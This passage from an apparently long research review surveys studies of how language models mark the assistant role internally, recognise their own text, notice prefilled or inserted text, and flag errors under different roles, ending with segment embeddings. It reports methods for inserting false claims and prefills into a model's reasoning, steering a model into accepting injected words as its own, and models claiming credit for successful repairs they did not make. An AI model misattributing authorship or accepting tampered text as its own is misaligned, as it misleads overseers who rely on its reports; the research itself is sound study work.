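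A layer counts as carrying the self-index if the assistant has the lowest ratio in at least 80% of the 75 held-out test texts. The researchers check this both on the message and at the last token before the reply. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth passes.

This criterion tests whether the difference is consistent, regardless of its size. $R_A$ is the smallest ratio whenever the user and system versions are the closest pair, so distances of 100, 101 and 102 would pass if they kept that order in every text, even though $R_A$ would be about 0.99. Showing that the mark matters therefore requires other measures.

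### How large the mark is

Thirteen of the 25 models passed. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version stood apart at all 64 layers and in all 75 held-out texts.

Li and colleagues then measured how much the role changes the model's predictions of the next token within the message. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small difference $\delta$ between two last-layer states, the divergence is approximately

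$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. Doubling $\delta$ quadruples the divergence. In the example with $R_A = 0.25$, the assistant version is on average four times as far from the other two as they are from each other, so its predictions should diverge about 16 times as much.

Across the 25 models, the ranking by this prediction closely matched the ranking by measured divergence (correlation 0.94). Doubling $1/R_A$ went with a roughly threefold increase in divergence instead of the expected fourfold, though the uncertainty range includes fourfold. In models that also recognised their own messages, the assistant version diverged a median of 5.1 times as much as the user and system versions did from each other. The median was 1.3 for models with only a self-index and 0.46 for the rest.

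The mark is also large compared with the effect of changing an ordinary word. The researchers put the text in a user message and changed one word in the sentence that introduced it, for instance from a hospital's record to a school's. The median change in predictions was 8% of the difference between the assistant and user versions in the models that recognised their own messages, and 81% in the models with neither ability.

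The role word comes before the message, so its influence could easily fade as more text follows. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99% of its size from the first third of the message to the last. The difference between the user and system versions kept only 50%, and the difference from an ordinary word kept 39%. In this model, attention apparently keeps bringing the assistant mark to new tokens, while other information from the start of the message weakens.

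### Asking models which messages are theirs

To test self-reference, the researchers asked, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The options were the AI assistant ("you"), the user and the system, in varying order. A model passed if it chose "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either other kind. Seven models passed:

| Model | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for other messages, higher value |
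|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.17 | 0.05 |

All seven also had a self-index. Six more models had the index without recognising their messages, and none recognised its messages without the index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance that all seven would fall among the 13 models with an index is

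$$\binom{13}{7} \Big/ \binom{25}{7} = \frac{1{,}716}{480{,}700} \approx 0.004$$

This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the models as independent, but the seven include two from the Qwen3.8 family and two from the gpt-oss family. "Recognise" also covers a wide range of results. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed even though it chose "you" for only 17% of its messages. Moonlight-16B-A3B, which has no self-index at the 80% threshold, chose "you" for 66% of assistant messages and 59% of others. It would have been an exception to the rule if the required margin had been 5 points instead of 10.

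A model can fail the main test even if it reads the tag. An assistant message that opens a conversation without any request is unusual, and a model might not identify a description of a ledger page as its own. Gemma-4-31B, for example, did not pass the main test but passed in natural order, where the message answered a request. Five of the 17 models that took this version passed, and again all of them had a self-index.

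Neither ability simply follows from general capability. A model's level, which ranged from having neither ability to having both, was unrelated to its published score on a test of graduate-level science questions or to the number of weights it uses per token. It correlated only moderately (0.42) with the total number of weights.

### What the template contributes

Chat templates often distinguish an assistant message by more than the role word. The templates of all seven models that passed the main test add something to the assistant's earlier messages. The gpt-oss template adds the name of the final answer's channel. The other five models' templates insert an empty reasoning block before the message, as though the model had answered without thinking first.

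This block matters a great deal in Qwen3.8-27B, whose template has an option to leave it out. Without reasoning, leaving it out lowered the probability of "you" for the model's own messages from 0.79 to 0.10. On the message text, the assistant version was then distinct at only 9 of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the model, so the model without the block would fail the paper's test for a self-index. The word "assistant" alone was not enough for this model to recognise its message in a single pass. When it could reason first, it still answered "you" for 63% of its messages without the block.

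The gpt-oss models depend less on the extra formatting. When Li and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to the two added tokens, the rate of "you" fell from 0.77 to 0.61 in gpt-oss-20b and from 0.97 to 0.94 in gpt-oss-120b. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index even though their templates add no such formatting, and Gemma-4-31B recognised its own messages in natural order from the role word alone. So the extra formatting is one of several ways to produce the mark.

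DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's template adds an end-of-sentence token after an assistant message, and the causal mask prevents the words of the message from attending to that later token. The assistant version was distinguishable at all 80 layers just before the reply, but at none of them on the message itself.

The template also complicates the paper's account of where the self-index comes from. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index, so the architecture can't be the cause. Li and colleagues conjecture that the index comes from reinforcement learning that trains models to act as agents, which must keep their own records apart from everything else. But the templates of the two older models also lack the empty reasoning block, and removing that block from Qwen3.8-27B's template nearly eliminated its index in the version without reasoning. Comparing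 one model before and after agent training, with the same template, would separate these explanations.

### Removing and installing the self-index

To find out whether models use the mark, the researchers edited it in six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. At each layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then replaced a state's values along these directions with the values from the other version. With $B$ for the matrix whose columns are the eight directions, $x$ for the original state and $y$ for the state from the other version, the edited state is

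$$x' = x + BB^\top (y - x)$$

This is the same kind of patch that Yu and colleagues used for a single role direction. Removal gives an assistant message the values from the user version, and installation gives a user message the values from the assistant version. The table shows how much of the gap in "you" answers each edit closed. At 100%, the edited message gets the answer "you" as often as the unedited other version.

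| Model | "You" for own and user messages, unedited | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.80 and 0.04 | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 0.97 and 0.00 | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 and 0.00 | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 and 0.00 | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 and 0.09 | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 and 0.05 | 90% | 103% |
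| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 and 0.00 | 100% | 9% |

Removal worked in every case. Installation worked well in most cases, but hardly at all in GLM-5.3-Flash, where even 64 directions per layer closed only 21% of the gap.

The edits did not damage the models in general. Under every edit, the models correctly answered at least 93% of questions that asked for the last number in the message or the product of two numbers. Edits along eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by no more than 0.15. This control is weaker for the models with small gaps. In MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, removing random directions closed 36% of the gap.

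Exchanging the values of user and system messages raised the rate of "you" by at most 0.10 in the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, so the claim depends on the assistant's values, not on just any change of role. But the eight directions capture whatever differs most between the assistant and user versions, including the effects of an empty reasoning block. The experiment therefore shows that this small part of the state controls the answer, but not that the directions encode ownership more generally.

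In the same models, the edits mattered most at the message's closing tokens and in the first two thirds of the layers. The closing tokens can carry a summary, so the model may not need to use every word of a message to identify its source.

### A game that depends on the source

A model might have directions that it uses only to answer the question "who wrote this?" Li and colleagues tested for this with a number-guessing game, without asking the model who wrote anything. One player sets a secret number and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer is the setter. If the message is an assistant message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is a user message, the model should make a guess.

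The researchers ran edits only on models that played correctly in eight trial games and could answer a simple question about the rules. MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B failed because they usually acted as the setter regardless of who had sent the announcement. The other models made no such mistakes in the trials. The table shows how the edits changed the share of games in which these models acted as the setter, in percentage points. The two values are for two slightly different system messages.

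| Model | Index removed from the model's own announcement | Index installed in the user's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0 and 0 | +5 and +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | −41 and −4 | 0 and 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 and −36 | +56 and +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −100 (one system message only) | +20 (one system message only) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 and 0 | +52 and +66 |

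Thirteen of the 18 edits moved the model towards the predicted role, and the other five had no effect. Random directions changed the share by at most two points. Because the directions used in the edits affect more than one behaviour, this is the best evidence that they carry information about the source rather than a specific answer.

Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B stopped identifying its own message as its own once the index was removed, but it still played the setter in all 100 games under both system messages, so it must have had another way to determine its role. The edits didn't change the role header, so the model could still have used the word "assistant" there when it began its reply.

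### Flagging errors under different roles

A message's role can also affect how critically a model treats the content. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. As in the self-index study, the model had not produced the text attributed to it. They then instructed the model to check its reasoning and correct any mistakes before answering.

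In the comparison conditions, an exact copy of the claim also appeared in a user message, in a calculator's output or in a system message that labelled it as memory. Another model judged whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong. These are the results for some of the models, with 30 problems each:

| Model and task | In reasoning only | Copy in a user message | Copy in a tool result | Copy in system memory |
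|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Phi-4, arithmetic | 20% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one outside role produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, with best results 23 to 93 percentage points above the baseline. One exception was gpt-oss-20b, which already flagged most errors in its own reasoning. The experiment used only problems where a model had failed to correct the claim without being told to check, so the baselines don't show how often models miss their mistakes in normal use. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

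The comparison conditions repeat the claim as well as changing its role, and the repetition could itself draw attention to the claim. But adding a second copy of the claim inside the reasoning raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate only from 17% to 23%, far below the 70% for system memory.

Further controls on the same model make it less certain that the role is responsible. Plain brackets around the copy gave 33%, and XML markup without a role gave 40%. A user message with no label gave 43%, about the same as the XML. In a system message, a meaningless tag gave 30%, while the label "memory" gave 70%. So on this task the system role added nothing beyond a visible boundary, and most of the gain came from the word "memory". Llama-3.3-70B's jump from 0% to 93% on logic problems is much larger, but the researchers did not run these controls there.

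The effect also has more to do with what a model mentions than with what it works out. When the claim appeared only in their reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B rarely pointed out the error, but they gave the correct final answer in 77% and 70% of cases. Moving the claim to another role did not significantly change how often they answered correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but do not treat their own reasoning as something to point out and reject.

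The same paper reports a related difference on problems the models had initially solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim in 83% of cases when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but in at most 3% when it came from an outside role. An instruction to trust the memory without checking raised the rate for outside claims to 70%, so the model's caution towards them is easy to override.

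It is unknown whether these effects depend on a self-index. A probe on Qwen2.5-72B's final layer could not predict which errors the model would flag, but it used a single averaged vector and may have missed the relevant signal. Results from two models tested in both studies suggest that recognising a message and criticising it are separate. Phi-4 did not recognise its own messages in the tests by Li and colleagues, yet moving the claim to an outside role raised its flagging rate from 20% to at least 93%. The same change made no significant difference for gpt-oss-20b, which recognised most of its messages, but its flagging rate was already high, which left little room for an increase.

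### Tags and style in gpt-oss-20b

The self-index seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that writing style outweighs the role tag. A difference in models can't explain the conflict, because both studies tested gpt-oss-20b. In the self-index study, the model identified the source of a message from its tag and the surrounding formatting alone. In Ye and colleagues' study, changing the tags on reasoning-like text hardly changed the role scores of the model's activations.

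The two studies' results most likely differ because they used different kinds of text. This is an inference, since neither study compared its results with the other's in this way. A description of a ledger page doesn't sound like a user or an assistant, so the tag is the main cue. The probes of Ye and colleagues could also identify the tag on neutral web text, and style outweighed the tag only in text with a strong style.

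The two studies also measure different things. Suppose an assistant tag adds 1 along some direction and a user tag subtracts 1, while assistant-like wording adds 3 and user-like wording subtracts 3. A user-like text then scores −3 + 1 = −2 in an assistant message, so a role probe assigns it to the user, and −4 in a user message. The self-index is the difference between these two scores, which is 2. It would also be 2 for assistant-like text, because comparing a text with itself cancels out style. A tag signal can therefore be perfectly consistent and still be too weak to outweigh style in a role probe, which uses the total.

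Which tokens each study examined may also affect its results. Ye and colleagues scored the words of a message but not its tags. In the edits by Li and colleagues, the model's answer about the source depended mainly on the tokens that close the message, which have no writing style. A model could represent a passage as user-like while reading its words and still report the correct source afterwards, especially if it can reason before answering, as gpt-oss-20b did.

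If this account is right, strongly styled text should leave the self-index mostly intact but make models misattribute messages more often. Edelman and colleagues found that misleading content misled GPT-5.4 but almost never Gemini 3.6 Flash, which partly supports the account and suggests that models rely on the two cues to different degrees. A stricter test would put casual questions, tidy answers and neutral descriptions in each of the three roles, then measure the role scores, the distance ratio and the model's own answer on the same text.

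## How models recognise text they generated themselves

The self-index marks a message as the assistant's even if the model didn't generate it. To recognise its own output, a model has to distinguish text it generated in the present context (on-policy text) from a prefill under the same role tag.

The key-value cache doesn't record which tokens the model sampled, so the model can only estimate whether it would have produced a given passage at that point in the context.

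### Surprise as evidence of authorship

One basis for this estimate is surprise, which is $-\ln p$ for a token with the predicted probability $p$ and is measured in nats. Output entropy is the average surprise to expect when the model samples the token itself:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w) \ln p(w)$$

If another writer chooses the token with probabilities $q(w)$, the average surprise is instead

$$-\sum_w q(w) \ln p(w)$$

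Suppose that after "The shop closes at" the model gives "six" a probability of 0.9 and "noon" 0.1. If the model samples the next word from these probabilities, its average surprise at that word equals its output entropy, 0.33 nats. If another writer picks either word equally often, the model's average surprise is 1.20 nats. Over 100 such tokens the totals would be about 33 and 120 nats, so a model that kept track of its surprise could tell its own text from the other writer's within a few sentences.

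Low surprise does not prove that a model wrote a text. A writer who always picks "six" causes an average surprise of only 0.11, which is less than the model's own sampling would cause. A model can also predict nearly every word of a famous speech that it has memorised but did not write.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

In the most detailed study of this cue, *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models continue their own text with unusual confidence. Output entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text, across model families and sizes.

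Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat output and 1.74 nats on web text. An entropy of 0.02 nats means that one token has a probability of about 99.7%, if a single alternative has the rest. An entropy of 1.74 nats corresponds to a choice between five or six equally likely tokens.

That comparison changes several things at once, since the web text had no chat template, covered other subjects and mostly came from people. A fairer test used five chat models' answers to 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read all the answers in an assistant message, in a user message and without a template. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant message. The base model, which has had only pretraining, read the same answers with nearly equal entropy whichever model had generated them.

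G. and Lindsey had five models each read answers generated by all five, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict than the others, Qwen should also have had lower entropy on Llama's answers than on its own. The chance of all five models matching would be 1 in $5^5 = 3{,}125$ if each model's lowest entropy fell on a random generator, though the five results are not fully independent.

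The gap in such comparisons was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters. Much of the contrast with web text must therefore come from the chat format and the kind of text, and only part from authorship.

The effect doesn't depend on the usual assistant style. When the system prompt told all five models to write as a pirate, or as a scientist, each still had the lowest entropy on its own text. Llama was also tested on text it had generated under one of eight personas, which it then read under the same persona or a different one. Entropy was lower when the personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant.

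### Model size and training stage

In models with about 2 billion weights, entropy on their own text is equal to or slightly higher than on other models' text. Larger models have lower entropy on their own text, and the difference grows steadily across models of about 8, 30 and 70 billion weights.

OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion weights, has published versions from each stage of training, so G. and Lindsey could see when the effect appears:

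| Training stage | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher in the user's turn and without a template |
| After preference tuning | Lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower in all three formats, with a wider gap |

Supervised fine-tuning ties the effect to the assistant role. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, extends it to other formats.

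It is surprising that these two stages are enough, because neither trains the model on text it samples during training. G. and Lindsey offer one possible explanation. The training loss usually counts only assistant tokens, which could make the model more confident in assistant turns. More confident sampling produces fewer surprising tokens, and a run of unsurprising tokens may raise confidence further. They tested the last step of this chain, but not the whole chain.

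### How surprise changes the next prediction

Even a base model shows some of this feedback. When G. and Lindsey sampled mainly the most likely tokens from Llama's base model, its entropy fell as the text went on. Entropy stayed about level with ordinary sampling and rose with more random sampling.

For a controlled test, they held a context fixed, appended a single token and measured the entropy of the next prediction. They repeated this with tokens from 20 ranks in the model's distribution, from the likeliest to quite unlikely ones. With $H$ for the entropy before the token, $S$ for the token's surprise and $\Delta H$ for the change in entropy, the results roughly followed a straight line:

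$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

$S - H$ is the excess surprise, or how much more surprising the token was than expected. Suppose, for illustration, that $a = 0.2$ and $H = 1$. A token with a surprise of 3 has an excess of 2, so $a(S - H)$ is 0.4. If $\beta$ is 0, entropy rises from 1 to 1.4. If $\beta$ is −0.3, it rises only to 1.1. With that same $\beta$, a token exactly as surprising as expected lowers entropy from 1 to 0.7.

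The measured slope $a$ was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative in chats, so in a chat entropy falls even when the model receives a token of ordinary surprise. But all the chat measurements were taken at the start of a reply, and the web passages had no equivalent point. Some of the drop may come from the first words of any reply, because they determine what the rest will be about.

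Tokens with different surprise also have different meanings, and meaning alone could affect the next prediction. To rule this out, G. and Lindsey looked for a representation of surprise inside the model. They grouped activations by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged each group, and the averages formed an ordered curve. Steering activations in the first half of the layers towards the high-surprise end of the curve raised output entropy, and steering them towards the low-surprise end lowered it.

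The model also represents its own output entropy, but steering along that representation barely changed the actual entropy. Across targets from 0 to 0.93 nats, the entropy moved by 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text.

Models represent surprise differently in their own text than in other text. The direction for surprise in the base model on web text was nearly perpendicular to the one in the chat model on its own replies, and the same was true of entropy. The directions were nearly as far apart when G. and Lindsey used the same chat model and format for both conditions, and filled the assistant's turns with either its own replies or another model's. This suggests that the model's internal states differ broadly between its own text and other text. However, the other model was a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters, so a difference in quality may have contributed.

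### Reporting a prefill

Lower entropy is an implicit kind of recognition, since the model's predictions change without the model saying who wrote the text. A model can also answer when asked directly whether someone else wrote part of its reply, and it seems to use other information to do this.

Chat models often settle on a topic before they write anything. Given the prompt "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct named the same few foods across 50 replies, while its base model varied much more. G. and Lindsey then started the reply with "Haggis is". The chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after this open prompt than after "Describe haggis", to which it would write those words anyway. This held for all eight subjects they tried. The base model showed the reverse, so the wording of the two prompts can't alone explain the increase.

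For the direct question, the system prompt told the model that researchers had written the start of its reply with a probability of 50%. The model answered the user, analysed its answer and gave a verdict. Before the verdict, G. and Lindsey replaced the cached keys and values of the user's message with those from the paired prompt. The answer and its cached states stayed as they were:

| User's prompt | Answer | Source of the new cache entries | Verdict without and with the patch |
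|---|---|---|---|
| "Think of a food" | Topic chosen by the model, such as pizza | "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled, then prefilled |
| "Think of a food" | Starts with the prefill "Haggis is" | "Describe haggis" | Prefilled, then not prefilled |

The false alarm in the first row occurred in all eight subjects for at least one timing of the patch. The second row covers the five subjects in which the model reliably noticed short prefills. Without the patch, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. The patch lowered it to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

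The patch worked even when the answer was complete, so the model can't have stored a finished verdict while writing. It must compare the answer with the cached states of the user's message when it analyses the answer.

G. and Lindsey conclude that these cached states hold an intended topic. A simpler reading is that they hold the request. After the patch, later tokens attend to a message that asks for haggis, so an answer about pizza looks wrong to any reader of the conversation. The unpatched cases are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food" and the model still flagged it. But an abrupt opening such as "Haggis is" may also have been a clue, since in a transcript printed with the paper, the model's own answer opens by stating which concept it chose.

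The researchers also tested whether the verdict depends on the representation of surprise. They split the patch's change to each layer's attention output into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. At least in this model and this task, the explicit report and the drop in entropy have different causes.

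### Changing the intention without changing the request

An earlier experiment by Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids the problem with the request. The user presented a sentence and asked Claude for the word that came to mind. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the assistant's turn, and the user then asked whether Claude had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident.

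Lindsey then ran the same conversation again, but added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the user's sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for having thought of bread. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, vectors for other words did not have this effect. Adding the matching word's vector after the prefill, at the question about the accident, didn't work either. Claude could still copy out the original sentence, so the vector had not simply replaced what it read.

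These controls make it likely that the model uses its earlier states to judge whether a word was its own. Those states might contain a finished prediction, or something less complete from which the model works out what it would have written. Among the Claude models tested, the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1.

Lindsey suggests that attention heads called "concordance heads" make the comparison. In these heads, the query would represent the word in the assistant's turn, and the key would represent the word that the earlier states had prepared. Later layers could use a good match as evidence that the model wrote the word. The experiment did not test for these heads.

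Open models show related abilities. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters detected 39.9% of the concepts that researchers had injected earlier in the conversation, once the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states. Its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected carried up to 1.66 bits of information, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) put Lindsey's question to ten open models in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters clearly separated prefilled from natural replies, and three Qwen models stopped separating them when the question mentioned tampering.

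### How often models notice a prefill

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether eight models could detect text inserted into their own. They used harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, to avoid text that a model might reject as harmful or out of character. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice across seven wordings. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, the opening of its reply or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written all the assistant's text.

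Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, when the inserted text was reasoning in favour of the option it normally rejects. It never raised a false alarm on its own untouched text. With no false alarms, this figure means that it noticed about 35% of the insertions:

$$\frac{35.2\% + 100\%}{2} = 67.6\%$$

The model had to answer without reasoning first. Under the most favourable prompting, it noticed 95% of the inserted reasoning, so the low rate partly reflects how the researchers asked.

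A model can also drop the inserted position and return to its usual choice. Opus 4.5 did this in 48.6% of the same cases. Across all models and settings, the correlation between noticing the insertion and reverting was only 0.08. When the researchers inserted the opening of a reply, Opus 4.5 noticed the insertion but went along with it in 28% of trials, and reverted without noticing in 12%. When they inserted a whole earlier turn, the figures were 4% and 28% respectively.

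Noticing the inserted text and reverting to the usual answer depend on different cues. In the original test, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself, after being told to argue for one option. Other models then reworded this text without changing the argument. For Opus 4.5, rewording multiplied the odds of noticing by 4.7, while arguing for the rejected option multiplied them by about 1.8. Arguing for the rejected option multiplied the odds of reverting by 32, while rewording made no clear difference. A model that reverts may therefore be following its preference without having recognised anything.

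Gemini 3 Flash noticed insertions by their direction and not by their style, so the cue for detection differs between models as well.

Longer transcripts contain many more clues, and some of them have little to do with authorship. On records of software repairs, Opus 4.5 separated its own turns from other models' turns well, but on chat logs it was close to chance. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues traced part of this to two confounds:

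- GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models more often claimed repairs that had succeeded than repairs that had failed, so their answers mixed authorship with credit for the result.
- The testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for its verdict, and its answers changed after the researchers removed them.

To keep such clues constant, they also replaced single assistant turns in fixed conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models on this test, with an AUROC of 0.80. When simply asked to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested six models on stories that another model had partly rewritten. All six located the altered passage more often than chance, but their accuracy depended heavily on which model had made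 the change.

### The dispute over perplexity

Earlier research mostly tested models on text shown outside the conversation that produced it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could distinguish its own text from human text, and that models which recognised their own text better also preferred it more strongly. In the same year, Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because models picked the answer they rated best.

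*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found that the chat model reliably distinguished its own text from human text, but the base model did not. The paper also identified a vector in the residual stream that could make the model claim or deny that it wrote a text.

Researchers disagreed about whether low perplexity explains these results. Wataoka and colleagues argued in 2024 that models acting as judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, and that a model's own text usually has low perplexity. Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity was a poor predictor of Llama's claims of authorship. The two findings are compatible because preferring a text is different from claiming to have written it. G. and Lindsey propose that low surprise drives the implicit effect on entropy and something else drives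 explicit reports.

The missing context matters too. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had models summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences and compared two ways of telling these summaries from the human ones. One used the model's perplexity, and the other a linear classifier trained on its activations. The table gives AUROCs with and without the article and instruction in front of the summary:

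| Model | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, no prompt | Activations, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.479 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.475 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.971 | 0.998 | 0.523 | 0.986 |

When the prompt is included, perplexity separates a model's own summaries from the BBC's almost perfectly. Without the prompt, perplexity doesn't separate them for the Llama models, and for Ministral it is lower on the BBC summaries, perhaps because Ministral's training data included some of the articles. A model judging an isolated text therefore needs other cues, and its activations evidently contain them. But the comparison was only with BBC summaries, so the classifier may have learned to detect the BBC's house style, or machine-written text in general, rather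 than one model's writing.

Memorised text gives more direct evidence against low surprise being the only cue. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short texts and measured the probability of the answer "Me". The probability was between 0.85 and 0.88 for the model's own summaries and near zero for human-written summaries, Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, although the model predicts the last two with very low entropy. Summaries written by the base model scored about as high as the Instruct model's own, so "Me" seems to mean text of a kind the model could have produced.

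Entropy still matters in comparisons between personas. G. had the model write summaries under 22 personas, such as a librarian or a dragon, and then asked the ordinary assistant about them. With $H_{\text{Asst}}$ for the assistant's average entropy on a persona's text and $H_p$ for the persona's own, the difference

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

had a correlation of −0.81 with the assistant's claims of authorship. When the model judged texts as a pirate, a dragon or another distinctive character, this kind of difference no longer worked. Its claims then depended on whether the character predicted the text with less entropy than the ordinary assistant would. The pirate gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.97 on the dragon's text, while the dragon gave it only 0.30 on the pirate's.

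Steering experiments support a causal role for entropy, but the effect is odd. G. steered the early layers along a direction linked to the entropy of upcoming predictions. Steering at full strength towards low entropy raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99 for both the model's own summaries and human ones, and steering towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05 for both. Most of this effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary's tokens, in either direction, made the model fail to recognise text it had generated.

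This complicates the division between implicit and explicit recognition, because here a change related to entropy did alter an explicit claim. But the tasks differ, because a model checking its own turn for a prefill can compare the answer with the states of the request, while a model judging an isolated summary cannot. Many models may also have no general advantage with their own text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), none of 15 models scored highest on its own text, although four did significantly better on it than on comparable models' text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten had generated a text, and they did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

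*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in method. The study tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, code and safety questions. Models often identified whichever text they rated as better written as their own. Their accuracy was close to perfect when the other text came from a much weaker model and below chance when it came from a stronger one. When a model had to choose between two texts, its accuracy largely followed how often it preferred its own text. Most models still did slightly better than chance when the other text came from an equally capable model.

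A result from St. Amand and colleagues suggests that models do not always use surprise when it is available. They put a single text in the assistant's turn, after the request that had originally produced it. Perplexity should separate the sources well there, as it did for Ardoin and colleagues. Yet when the other texts came from equally capable models, every tested model scored within five percentage points of chance. A model's own replies are harder to tell apart from other models' replies than from human summaries, which may explain part of the failure. Fine-tuning three open models for recognition in one format generally helped them in other formats too, so they can learn to use some cue that they otherwise neglect. It also made them prefer their own text more often, by a median of 25 percentage points when they compared two texts, so they may rely partly on which text they prefer.

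## Adding the source of each token to the model's input

A role tag marks only the edges of a message, so attention has to carry the role to every token in between. Qwen3.8-27B did this well in the self-index tests, but those messages had only about 50 to 65 tokens. A document or tool result can have thousands. Several designs therefore mark every token before the first layer. The software that builds the sequence already knows which tokens came from the user, a document or the model, so it can supply each token's role as a second input.

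### Segment embeddings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained partly to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. To tell the two passages apart, it added one of two learned vectors, called segment embeddings, to each token's embedding.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, adapted this idea to chat models. If $t_m$ is the $m$-th token and $r_m$ its role, the token's residual stream starts as

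$$x_m = E_{\text{tok}}[t_m] + E_{\text{seg}}[r_m]$$

The table $E_{\text{seg}}$ holds one learned vector for each of four roles: system, user, data and the model's own output. In a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the table adds only 16,384 weights, which fine-tuning trains together with the rest.

Such a vector makes the cache for a pasted "Paris" differ from the cache for one the model sampled, provided the software labels the pasted word as data. A prefill still looks like generated text unless the software gives it a separate label.

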